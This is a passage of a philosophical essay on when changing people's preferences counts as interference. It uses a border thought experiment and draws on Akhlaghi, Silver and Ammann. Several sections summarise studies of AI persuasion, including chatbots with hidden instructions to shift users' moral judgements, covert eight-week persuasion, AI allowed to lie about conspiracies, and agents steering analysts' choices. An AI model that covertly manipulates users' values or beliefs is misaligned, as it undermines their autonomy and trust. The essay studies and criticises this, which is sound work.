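They conclude that designers must either accept a great deal of inaction or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Designers cannot use the formal model to make that decision, because the same numbers fit very different changes. Ratings that go from 2 to 9 could describe Bob's slide into conspiracy theories or someone's growing love of jazz, an example Ammann uses to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes of value.

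### A neighbour that aims to please

Suppose the civilization across the border sincerely wants to satisfy whoever is there, at every moment, for centuries to come. If residents resemble the one in the example, it has a reason to get each of them to try Q once, even though each would rate the experience at only 2. It could do this without lies or threats. From then on, it would record an average satisfaction of 9 instead of 6, and residents who remembered the old life would agree that they were better off.

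A civilization that aims to satisfy people could therefore still turn them into people who want different things. It could also use the second method that Krueger and colleagues described, by admitting the emigrants who are easiest to please and discouraging the rest. A human government that judged itself by how content its citizens were could have the same problem, since it could do well by raising children to want very little.

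None of this shows that Q is bad for the resident or that her later love of it is not her own. She may have learned during that first period that Q is better than she thought. But her later score would also be 9 if she had learned nothing and the civilization had merely found a taste it could easily satisfy. A neighbour that looked only at the score would have no reason to care which had happened.

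### How far chatbots move people now

Before blaming a recommender system or chatbot for changing what people want, we need to know how much their answers change without it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked about 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical kidney patients should receive the only available organ. Participants made 60 such choices in each of three to five sessions within about two weeks, with six of the comparisons repeated. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. Some seemed to settle on a simpler way of deciding, while others varied more or less at random.

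Nobody was trying to influence these people. If an interviewer questioned residents before and after they saw the border, some would reverse their answers even if the sight had no effect, so she would need a comparison group who had not seen it. She would also have to separate second thoughts from tiredness. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system should respond to second thoughts and ignore tiredness, though both look the same in a record of choices.

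Deliberate persuasion by AI can be very effective in the short run. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions with an AI system or a human persuader. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved people's agreement about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions, moved it about 8 points more than the neutral chat, even though they had prepared for hours and could win cash.

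The AI systems seem to have had an advantage because they supplied more information. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. Persuasion also depended more closely on how many factual claims a persuader made than on how many accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

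Ben's case assumed that he got a true answer. A resident who gets thirty claims in a quarter of an hour may be worse off, because she cannot check them all and would not notice the bad ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems allowed to lie could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. People trusted the AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at misleading people, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief.

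Facts also seem to account for most of the effect when AI systems talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), belief in conspiracies fell by about 12 points when the AI supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not noticeably weaken the effect. This fits Colburn's idea that an influence is suspect only if it depends on staying hidden, although these participants knew only that the AI would try to persuade them, not why particular arguments would work on them.

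Much of the effect wears off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of it was still there after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, when an average effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. If 40% had survived each month, almost nothing would have remained by then, so a small part of the change may be lasting. (The two studies used different AI models and questions, which makes this a rough comparison.)

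### Hidden and open influence

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people were given chatbots to use for eight weeks. Some of the chatbots quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The rest were ordinary, but some of their users had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over the eight weeks, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

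A likely explanation is that economic policy seldom comes up when people ask for recipes or help with an email. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through an open attempt at persuasion. Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not yet appeared outside them.

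The result suggests that, at the border, a more effective influence is not necessarily a more objectionable one. A promise that banned only secret persuasion would still let the civilization use open conversation, the stronger method. But a resident can refuse an open conversation, and if she accepts, she knows roughly what is happening to her. Dev had neither protection, because he watched the display without knowing that someone had chosen it to influence him. His case also differs from the eight-week experiment, where the hidden arguments were scattered and concerned a topic many people rarely think about.

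The evidence is less clear on whether chatbots shift opinions without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations changed people's views even when the AI had no instructions to take a side, and the effect was stronger on people who initially disagreed with it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no detectable persuasion when a model gave information in its usual way, but a large effect when it was instructed to argue a side. Differences in topic or between speech and text might explain the conflicting results.

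A conversation can also make people doubt their views without persuading them to adopt others. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, AI conversations made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but attempts to make them more confident failed. If the same were true of views about how to live, talking to the civilization might leave more residents in Eve's position than in Ana's. They would doubt the life they had without firmly wanting another.

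### Opinions, habits and core preferences

Nearly all these experiments measured opinions. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide what people want into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A view on one economic policy doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Like Ben's choice, it can change just because someone learns a fact, for instance about taxes.

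A change in what people do doesn't necessarily mean a change in their values either. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) had some of their roughly 4,000 American participants talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own spending. The assistant generally advised people to cut back. Its advice changed both their planned and actual spending but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged. These people seem to have adopted a new way to pursue a goal they already had, managing their money well.

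People can like an adviser without acting on the advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but gave no more or less to charity after talking to them. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI system set to raise money for Save the Children increased giving from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. Their system was instructed to persuade, which may explain why the two studies' results differ. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

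A study of core preferences would have to look for longer-lasting and broader changes, such as in whom people want to spend their lives with or what they would give up for their work. Kanwal and Tran mention people who come to depend emotionally on AI therapists and AI romantic partners, which is closer to such a change than a new opinion on taxes is. But if a person wanted to spend more and more time with an AI companion, that would not show that the companion was good for her, since an addict's craving also grows. To find out, researchers would have to measure her well-being by some standard other than how much she wants to continue.

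In the experiment that comes closest to the question of authenticity, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) asked 50 experienced data analysts to work with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At several points the evidence supported two reasonable methods. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

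Afterwards, more than half of them rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may well have found the arguments convincing, and a view can become one's own that way. But if the coin had landed the other way, most of them would presumably have defended the opposite method just as sincerely. People have less at stake in choosing a method than in choosing a life. Still, if a border official asked Dev whether the wish to leave was his own, the official could not learn much from a confident yes.

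## A right to try a new life and a right to refuse it

People, like chatbots, try to change each other's minds. When Ana says she wants to leave, her brother may argue with her, hide her papers or threaten never to speak to her again. If he were the one leaving, he might press her just as hard to come with him. Two philosophers have recently proposed moral rights that bear on such pressure. One right protects people who want to try a life that will change them, and the other protects people who would rather stay as they are.

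### Stopping someone for her own good

In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when we may try to prevent another person from choosing to have what Paul calls a transformative experience. In one of his cases, Jill wins a full scholarship to a university far from her village. Her childhood sweetheart Jack, who hopes to spend his life in the village, considers trying to stop her. In another, Charlie wonders whether to talk his brother Adam out of becoming a parent. Akhlaghi counts force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion as interference, though some may be harder to justify than others.

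Akhlaghi considers three rules for when Charlie may interfere. Charlie could do so if parenthood would change Adam for the worse, if interfering would be in Adam's best interests, or if becoming a parent would not maximise Adam's expected utility. Each requires Charlie to know something that Akhlaghi thinks he cannot know. Parenthood is good for some people and bad for others, and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be for Adam. Charlie may have felt joy when he held his own baby, but Adam has a different history and might feel fear and resentment. Adam may also want different things once he is a father, so even a perfect forecast would not settle whether his present or future interests should count.

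Akhlaghi also assumes that we may act only if we have good reason to believe that the conditions permitting our action are met. On that assumption, all three rules would forbid us from ever interfering with a transformative choice. But we may obviously stop someone who wants to go on a killing spree to find out what it is like, even though we don't know what it would be like for him.

Anyone who accepted Pettigrew's reply to Paul will think this argument is too hasty, because data about similar parents could help Charlie make a reasonable estimate of the odds. Ana's brother has weaker evidence, since the emigrants may be quite unlike her.

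### The right to find out

Akhlaghi argues that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for themselves whether to discover, by making a transformative choice, how their lives will go and who they will become. Everyone else has a matching duty not to interfere. The right rests on the value of making oneself. Adam cannot control what sort of father he will become, but he can control whether he finds out, and this lets him later see himself as someone he partly made. Because the right belongs to the person who faces the choice now, Charlie need not weigh the present Adam against a future one.

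Other moral reasons can outweigh the right. The victims' lives outweigh the would-be killer's right, and Akhlaghi thinks we may also stop a friend from cutting off the lower half of his body to learn what that is like. The right is stronger when a choice is more likely to change someone's core preferences, so we need a much stronger reason to stop someone from going to university than from eating her first cheeseburger. By this standard, Ana's right to choose whether to leave would be among the strongest.

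Akhlaghi's most contested claim is that even rational persuasion can breach the right. A good argument respects Ana's ability to reason, but her brother might offer it so early or so forcefully that she cannot think it through for herself. He might also speak as if he knew what life over there would be like for her. Akhlaghi told the University of Cambridge that giving factual information to someone who asks for it can be justified. So her brother could say that he would miss her or, if she asked, that emigrants lose their land, but he would be wrong to tell her that she would be miserable.

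Philosophers disagree about whether honest argument can wrong anyone in this way. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* describes a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, which protects people only against non-rational influences. *Wrongful rational persuasion online* is closer to Akhlaghi, because it argues that some cases of rational persuasion share some of the features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong.

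At the border, the right mainly protects Ana and Chloe from their own community. It counts against a guard locking the gate, an employer threatening to sack Chloe if she crosses again, and neighbours pestering Ana until she drops the idea. A government may still build a better hospital in the hope that people will stay, because that improves Ana's options without interfering in how she chooses between them.

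### Does this need a new right?

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, 2025) think Akhlaghi has noticed something important but described it badly. They point out that he gives little argument for the right beyond calling it highly plausible and appealing to the value of self-making.

They also object that his account handles what we cannot know no better than the three rules do. In one of his examples, a friend wants to mutilate himself, and Akhlaghi says that we may protect him from gratuitous harm. But to call the result harm, we must already believe that the experience would be bad for him, which is the kind of judgement the account was supposed to do without. The killing spree does not raise this problem, because there we would step in to protect other people.

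Another objection, from Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald, is that the right cannot hold for a wide range of transformative choices and, on its most plausible reading, would hold for many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. For example, we could say the killer never had a right to his spree, so there was no right for his victims' lives to outweigh.

Chloe's case suggests the opposite fault. By her tenth visit she would have little left to discover about the other life, but her claim to go would surely be as strong as it was the first time. Not all emigrants leave to discover who they will become. A man with a failing heart who crosses the border for a cure wants to go on living, and his claim to leave does not depend on curiosity about himself.

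They would instead drop the new right and keep what they call Akhlaghi's core insight, that interference in other people's transformative choices is justified much less often than we usually suppose. They describe all three rejected rules as ways of interfering for the person's own good. On this approach, Ana's brother should be slow to stop her for her own good, because he is poorly placed to know what is good for her. His ignorance matters less if he wants to stop her because their mother needs her. This position seems more modest and easier to defend, and Ana loses little by it, since an ordinary right to leave would already protect her from the guard at the gate.

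### The right to stay as one is

Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, accepts most of Akhlaghi's picture but reverses the question, asking when we may compel someone to undergo a transformative experience. He uses "compel" in a weak sense. Someone who moves to one side of a footpath compels an oncoming walker to take the other, though the walker could refuse and risk a collision. Compelling the walker needs very little justification, but Silver thinks compelling someone to change who she is needs far more.

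Silver's main example comes from the film *The Terminator*, in which Sarah Connor learns that she will have a son who proves essential to humanity's war against intelligent machines. He imagines a version in which a man from the future demands that she have the child. Perhaps she ought to agree, given the stakes, but Silver thinks the demand could still wrong her.

He adds two less dramatic cases. Samuel, who is seventeen, has enough credits to skip his last year of school. His parents may make him attend school, but Silver thinks they would wrong him by forcing him to start university early, even if it made him happier. In the second case, someone takes a job in a country with a very different culture and expects their spouse to come too. This expectation becomes less appropriate the more their life there would differ from their current one. The second case closely resembles that of a couple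 at the border.

Silver explains such cases by saying that people have a right to affirm who they have been by declining to make a transformative choice. He argues that a right to carry out existing plans would not be enough, because it would still be wrong to impose a transformative choice on a young adult who had no plans. Like Akhlaghi, he grounds the right in self-authorship, but he gives self-authorship a larger role. Drawing on historical accounts such as Christman's and Mele's, he suggests that a person must have helped shape her values for them to count as hers and not just as urges that move her.

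A resident who wants to stay need not prove that her village is as good as the other side, because the right does not depend on how good her life is. She could forfeit the right by living in a way that violates other people's rights, as Silver thinks a bully does. He also accepts that morality may sometimes require people to undergo a transformation. But he suggests that people may owe it to themselves not to change capriciously, and that those who comply with such a requirement may violate a duty of self-respect.

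Someone who has only just become autonomous has made few choices of her own to affirm, so Silver accepts that the right he proposes does not protect her in the same way. A fifteen-year-old would then have a weaker claim to stay as she is than her grandmother. An adult whose government had always hidden the truth about the border from her might also have a weaker claim. The civilization might argue that changing such people takes nothing from them, because others made them what they are.

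*An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* argues in reply that interfering with certain aspects of a person can infringe her rights even if other people's interference would have produced those aspects anyway. If a school had moulded her, for example, that would not give anyone else permission to do the same.

### Changes that nobody chose

The two rights seem compatible if Ana may go and her neighbour may stay. Silver suggests that they may be parts of a single, more general right. But they conflict because people at the border also change without choosing to.

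Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, call a transformation voluntary if the person chose it, involuntary if it was an unintended result of something she did, and nonvoluntary if it simply happened to her, as with Primo Levi's imprisonment in Auschwitz. They think that many transformations, perhaps most, are unchosen, such as those brought about by serious illness or forced migration.

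Akhlaghi confines his argument to voluntary cases and says that other cases raise different ethical questions. Silver's right to decide against a transformative choice also applies only when someone is offered one. Dev chose to watch a display but did not choose to want to leave afterwards, so any transformation was involuntary. If years of looking across the border transform Ana and Eve, the change is nonvoluntary, and neither right as stated applies to it.

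The nonvoluntary category also includes cases that raise very different complaints. Carel and Kidd mention Lucy Westenra in *Dracula*, whom a vampire transforms against her will, and people who suffer accidents or illnesses. Lucy can blame the vampire, but most sick people have no one to blame. Ana is in neither position, because the people whose conduct unsettled her were leading their own lives and not trying to affect her.

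Emigrants affect those who stay behind in the same way. Suppose a schoolteacher wants to go on exactly as he is, but half the families in his village leave and the school closes. Each family exercised its right to try a new life, and together they ended the life he wanted to affirm. They may even have compelled him to change, in Silver's weak sense. But Silver says that the right he describes is not simply a right to a continuous life, so the teacher cannot use it to demand that the families stay. That demand would take away their choice entirely, while he can still choose whether to adapt at home or follow them. He could more reasonably ask for a year's notice, or for help in keeping a smaller school open.

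### What someone who does not want to look can ask

Silver distinguishes a privilege, which means having no duty to do something, from a claim, which places a duty on other people. A resident has at least the privilege, because she has no duty to look across the border, accept an invitation or keep an open mind. It is harder to say whether she has a claim against being shown anything.

Ana probably does have a right to refuse deliberate attempts to change her. Silver says he means by "compulsion" only what Akhlaghi means by "interference", which includes manipulation and persuasion. Dev could therefore complain about a display that someone chose in order to change him, even though he was free to walk out. This doesn't give Ana a similar complaint about neighbours she merely sees.

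The closest thing to a right not to be shown something is found in medicine, where some patients do not want to know their test results. *The Right to Know* describes Roberto Andorno's argument that telling them anyway violates their autonomy, because it takes away their choice to remain ignorant. But a doctor can usually respect that wish by withholding the results from one person, whereas people across the border would have to hide their ordinary lives from everyone who could see them, including residents who wanted to look.

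A resident also could not insist on informed consent before every exposure. In *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023) argue that the principle is already inadequate for transformative medical decisions. Exposure adds another difficulty, because fully informed consent would require her to know what she was about to see. If someone warned her that people beyond the next hill do not age, the warning might reveal the fact she hoped to avoid.

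She can fairly make requests that are easy for others to meet. Once she has said no, nobody should send her more invitations or arrange displays for her. She can ask her emigrant sister to leave the new life out of her letters, but she cannot ask her sister not to tell anyone else about it, or expect others not to answer Ben's questions.

She might also ask for a screen along the border, with openings for people who want to look. This seems fair if the openings are easy to find, because people can still decide to look later but cannot undo having looked. An open view makes it hard not to look, but a screen would influence people too, by nudging them towards not looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on transformative experience describes nudges as making one choice more likely while leaving the others available. Judging by the students in Beijing who did not use their free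 access to foreign news, many residents would never walk to an opening, so those who favour contact would have some reason to object.

Adults who wanted more protection could move inland to a village where everyone agreed to do without news from the border. Their children would not have agreed to this, and a right to try another life is of little use to someone who has never heard of any other life. The parents could reasonably ask outsiders not to advertise to the children. But once the children were old enough to choose, it would be unreasonable to ask outsiders to help keep them from learning that they could leave.

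## When showing someone a better life is interference

Families who move inland to escape the view may feel that the civilization has already broken its promise to leave them alone, because it unsettled them by living where they could see it. Other residents will answer that letting people see the truth is never interference. Each argument has at least one flawed step.

### The argument that being seen breaks the promise

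1. The civilization promised not to interfere with the human society.
2. Knowingly changing people's core preferences without their consent is interference.
3. The civilization knows that letting residents see it will change some of their core preferences, and those residents have not consented.
4. So letting itself be seen breaks the promise.

What the civilization promised depends on what both sides understood when they made the agreement. If they could already see each other and the humans didn't ask for a screen, the agreement is hard to read as a ban on being seen. The humans would have a stronger complaint if the civilization had lived out of sight at the time and moved up to the border later. Whether Ben can waive the promise by asking a question depends on who received it. If the human government did, he can't, because his neighbours will hear the answer too. If each resident did,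 he can, but only for himself.

The claim that anyone who knowingly changes people's core preferences interferes with them is much too broad. A pianist who practises with her windows open may know that a child or two on her street will come to want a musical life. A couple expecting a baby may know that their own parents will soon care about little else. Neither the pianist nor the couple interferes with anyone. Residents also knowingly change each other's preferences, since every family that leaves knows it will unsettle some who stay. The claim also doesn't cover Eve, who ranks the two lives as she always did but now enjoys hers less.

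A civilization can foresee the end of a whole society, while the pianist foresees only some music lessons, so the civilization has good reason to take more care. But a rich human country also draws people away from poorer ones, and we don't usually accuse it of interfering with them just by being rich.

If the civilization knows what effect it will have, it also knows that hiding will leave some residents accepting death at eighty who would otherwise have come to want a longer life. If knowing about an effect on people's values were enough for interference, hiding would be interference too, and nobody could keep the promise. A defender of the argument could say that hiding only preserves the values residents would have had with no neighbour. But they do have a neighbour, and it is unclear why Ben, who wants to know about it, should have to live as if it did not exist.

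### The argument that the truth leaves people free

1. The civilization shows residents only what is true.
2. True information takes no options away.
3. People remain free to choose if nobody has misled them and they have lost no options.
4. An influence that leaves people free to choose is not interference.
5. So showing residents a better life is not interference.

Dev's display shows that true information can mislead. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that 90% of emigrants thrive and that only half do. The display introduces him to ten emigrants who really are thriving. If someone had picked the ten at random, Dev should be more than 99% sure that 90% of emigrants thrive. The chance that all ten would be thriving is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if 90% thrive, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, if half do.

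But suppose the civilization would have found ten thriving emigrants to show him in either case. Seeing them is then no evidence, and he should stay at 50%. If he doesn't know how the civilization chose the ten, he may go from 50% to 99% without hearing anything false. Telling him how it chose them would correct the mistake.

A person can also lose something through an influence that takes away none of their options. Eve can still do everything she used to do, but she can no longer do it without knowing what she is missing.

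The argument also wrongly assumes that an influence is harmless if it leaves people free to choose. Suppose a man's wife has left him, and every morning someone sends him an accurate photograph showing how happy she is now. He knows where the photographs come from and can respond however he likes, but the sender still wrongs him. If the sender had promised to leave him alone, a single photograph would break that promise.

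### Three people who came to love jazz

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the philosopher Nora Ammann looks at the whole process by which someone's values change, and argues that some changes are legitimate and others are not. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it applies to the procedures of political institutions.

She illustrates the difference with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel fell asleep at a concert his friend adored, but he suspects there is something in the music that he can't yet hear. He listens closely for several weeks, struggles at first, and gradually comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it too. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing videos about it. Within weeks, Finley is going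 to jazz concerts and reading books about it. All three end up with the same love, so the merits of jazz cannot explain why Elsa's case is troubling and Daniel's is not.

Ammann argues that Daniel directed the change himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Elsa may have chosen to go to the first few meetings, but the cult's methods then took away her control over the process. Finley's case is mixed. Finley did not set out to appreciate jazz, and the company built its system to make money, perhaps in ways that encourage compulsive watching. But this is far milder than what the cult did. Ammann offers her account as a starting point and allows for grey areas.

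Ben resembles Daniel, and Dev resembles Finley unless the display had a much stronger hold on him than a stream of videos would. The legitimacy of a change depends on whether the person could stop it partway. Ana did not start her own change, but if it came from years of looking across the border, she could have stopped it at any time by moving inland. Chloe started hers and could have stopped it by coming home early. Neither woman can undo having seen the other life, but that should not count against the changes. Daniel can't choose to stop hearing what he now hears in jazz either, and very little learning would be legitimate if people had to be able to undo it.

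Even that requirement is sometimes too demanding. One reader compared certain changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping in the middle is dangerous, and suggested that such a change could be acceptable if the person would endorse it both now and after ideal reflection. Ammann doubts each of us has a single ideal self to consult. She admits that her standard would forbid some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but thinks abandoning the standard would risk something much worse.

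Ammann also thinks AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes, because a person may suffer a moral harm if she loses the ability to develop new values freely. This is a reason not to keep the promise by hiding. The civilization doesn't have to advertise, just as Daniel's friend didn't have to take him to a concert. But if it jams the emigrants' calls home, or tells Ben there is nothing to see, it blocks a change he was entitled to make. The same is true of a human government that does these things. And if the civilization put up a screen because it had decided that residents were better off staying content, it would be choosing their values for them.

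### Teaching, conditioning and making someone new

C. S. Lewis was more interested in whether the people who shape someone's values believe in those values themselves. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagines a Roman father teaching his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on a value he thinks binds them both. Lewis calls this initiation and compares it to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. If the father doesn't believe it but thinks it useful for boys to believe it, he is conditioning his son, as a poultry-keeper raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis feared that science would eventually let a few "conditioners" decide the values of every later generation.

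By Lewis's standard, it matters whether the people who chose Dev's display think a very long life is worth wanting or merely want more emigrants. But sincerity is not enough to rule out interference, since the members of Elsa's cult may truly love jazz. And a bored teacher does not wrong her pupils by explaining a proof she no longer cares about, because they can check it for themselves.

Lewis also held that without an objective moral law, anyone who shapes other people's values is a tyrant. Carlsmith disagrees. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. You can divert it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy, and you know that Bob will soon receive a powerful machine and use it to create more joy. If you divert the boulder, you have chosen what Bob will want, but Carlsmith thinks Bob is as free as anyone else, because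 he can deliberate for as long as he likes and nobody is threatening him. Likewise, if you learned that a powerful being had created you because it foresaw your present goals, you would be as free to quit your job as before.

Breaking into Alice's house at night and altering her brain so that she loved joy would be very different, because Alice already exists and does not want this. Much everyday influence lies between these cases. Parents, friends and artists shape people who are still partly unformed, and Carlsmith has no complete rule for when this is acceptable. He thinks it matters whether the person consents, understands what she is getting into and can decline, and how the influence reaches her. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. He adds that brainwashing people into holding certain values would not be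 acceptable even if those values were objectively true.

If he is right about Bob, Ana's wish to leave is just as free even though the civilization predicted it. But Ana already exists, as Alice does, so the civilization can't defend changing her as if it had created someone new. Children born within sight of the border are harder to classify. They never held the older generation's values, so nobody has changed those values in them. But they already exist, and both their parents and what they see across the border will help to shape what they want.

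### Six tests for the five cases

People who accuse others of interfering tend to rely on one of six tests. The table is based on the assumption that whoever answered Ben meant only to inform him, and that Chloe's hosts let her spend the month as she liked.

| Sign of interference | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone meant to change the person's wants | no | no | no | yes | no |
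| The influence works only while the person does not know about it | no | no | no | perhaps | no |
| It bypassed the person's judgement | perhaps | no | perhaps | perhaps | perhaps |
| Someone tailored it to the person | no | only to his question | no | yes | no |
| The person could not stop partway | no, but stopping was hard | no | no | perhaps | no, but stopping was hard |
| Someone else gained | no | no | no | unknown | no |

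Whether someone intended to change your preferences is a poor test of whether they wronged you. In Colburn's example, a friend lends you a Handel recording in order to change your taste, and does nothing wrong. Recommender systems, meanwhile, can learn manipulative strategies that nobody intended. Intention matters more when there is a promise. Someone who has promised to leave you alone breaks that promise by pressing the record on you, however good it is.

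It can be hard to tell whether an influence is covert in Colburn's sense, meaning that it would stop working if the person knew about it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of these scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. With the first chatbot, where people had started out strict, their average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where they had started out lenient, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings did not change significantly with the second chatbot.

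Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues conclude that they were unaware of the influence. But someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to change her mind and like it no less for that. Even if nobody noticed, the new judgements might have survived disclosure. To find out, the researchers could have told participants about the instructions and asked for their ratings again. (The chatbot also pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out, though the control ratings began near the middle and had less room to drift.)

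*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI systems, sets out criteria for whether a chatbot has distorted a user's values. It has not if she reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents her own values, or if the AI corrects a factual mistake and her values adjust naturally. Ben would pass easily, but Dev might pass too, just as he might meet Frankfurt's condition.

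Mele's idea of bypassing has a different limitation. Comparison may have bypassed Ana's judgement, but nobody did that to her.

Tailoring is often a kindness, as when a teacher chooses an example that a particular pupil will understand. Whether it is acceptable depends on its purpose. Suppose the civilization has a thousand accurate displays. It could rank them by how well each would help Dev understand life across the border, or by how likely each would be to make him leave. If the one he saw ranks near the top for understanding, he has little to complain about. If it ranks first for persuading him to leave and nine-hundredth for understanding, the civilization has used its knowledge of him to get around his judgement.

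Knowing who gains helps us guess which ranking someone used. A company that earns money for every minute of viewing has a reason to choose whatever keeps people watching. But a neighbour who wanted only Dev's happiness could manipulate him too, and a surgeon who profits from an operation may still explain it fairly.

Being able to stop partway limits the damage, because a person who begins to feel pushed can walk away. But this would help Dev only if something prompted him to stop, and a display designed for him might prevent that.

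Intention and tailoring matter mainly for judging whether the civilization kept its word, and covertness and bypassing for judging whether the new want is the person's own.

### When the neighbour can predict everything

Moral philosophers often distinguish the effects a person intends from those she merely foresees. A dentist foresees that drilling will hurt, but she does not drill to cause pain. Similarly, the civilization might say that it intends only to live its own life and merely foresees that this will unsettle Ana. The distinction is less clear if the civilization can predict the effect of everything it lets residents see.

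Suppose a society with a superior way of life plans some towers near its border. White and grey towers would cost the same, but it predicts that 40 of its neighbour's residents would leave home if the towers were white, and 25 if they were grey. If it chooses white to attract emigrants, it intends the 15 extra departures. But it is also trying to influence where those 15 people live if it chooses grey to keep them at home. It could ignore the prediction and choose the colour it prefers, but that seems careless if different paint would spare some residents years of discontent.

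To tell whether the civilization intended the extra departures, we can ask whether predicting them affected its choice. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering relies on a similar comparison. If the civilization would have built white towers with nobody watching, those departures are a side effect, no matter how accurately it foresaw them. So intended departures still differ from side effects when prediction is perfect, but the difference now depends on the civilization's reasons, which residents can't see because the towers look the same either way.

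Residents could ask for arrangements that require less trust. When the civilization has no preference between two designs, it could let the residents choose or toss a coin in front of them. It could also agree to build near the border the same way it builds everywhere else, so that residents don't have to wonder whether it put something there for them to see. It may not be able to avoid predicting how each resident will react, but it can agree not to use those predictions when it decides what to show.

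An unintended effect can still be a reason to act differently. A factory owner who knows that her waste is poisoning a river has to stop, even though she never meant to poison it. The comparison doesn't fit Ana, who may be glad of what she saw, but it fits Eve somewhat better. If a small change would spare Eve much unhappiness without stopping others from looking, the civilization ought to make it, whether or not the promise requires it.

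### An offer too good to refuse

Suppose the civilization offers Ana two hundred healthy years if she moves. The offer is honest and she may decline, but she can't imagine doing so. Any unsolicited offer, large or small, probably breaks a promise to leave people alone. A separate question is whether an offer can wrong Ana by being too good. Bioethicists have long debated a smaller version of this question, about paying people to take part in medical research.

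Wertheimer (2014), in *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Recruitment*, argued that payment never coerces, because threats reduce people's options and offers add to them. A patient who agrees to surgery because he would otherwise die is not coerced. Many people who work on research ethics disagree. In a survey Wertheimer reports, 65% thought payment was coercion if it led people to take part who otherwise would not, and 82% thought so if participants felt it left them no reasonable alternative.

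Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on what the proposer already owes the other person. On the standard analysis, which Millum and Garnett explain in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, a proposal coerces someone if it threatens to violate her rights or to leave a duty to her unfulfilled, and she has no reasonable alternative to accepting. Suppose the civilization could easily cure a dying human child. If it has a duty to help when the parents ask, offering the cure only if they emigrate is a threat to withhold something it owes them. If it has no such duty, the same proposal is a generous offer.

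An offer that does not coerce may still be what bioethicists call an undue inducement. According to Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues think this requires a highly attractive offer that undermines someone's judgement and leads her to take serious risks with her fundamental interests. On this view, the risk makes the inducement wrong. In *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004), Emanuel argued that research that meets the other ethical requirements cannot unduly induce anyone, because those requirements rule out a substantial risk of serious harm. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch add in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?* that if joining a study is reasonable apart from the payment, no payment can make it unreasonable.

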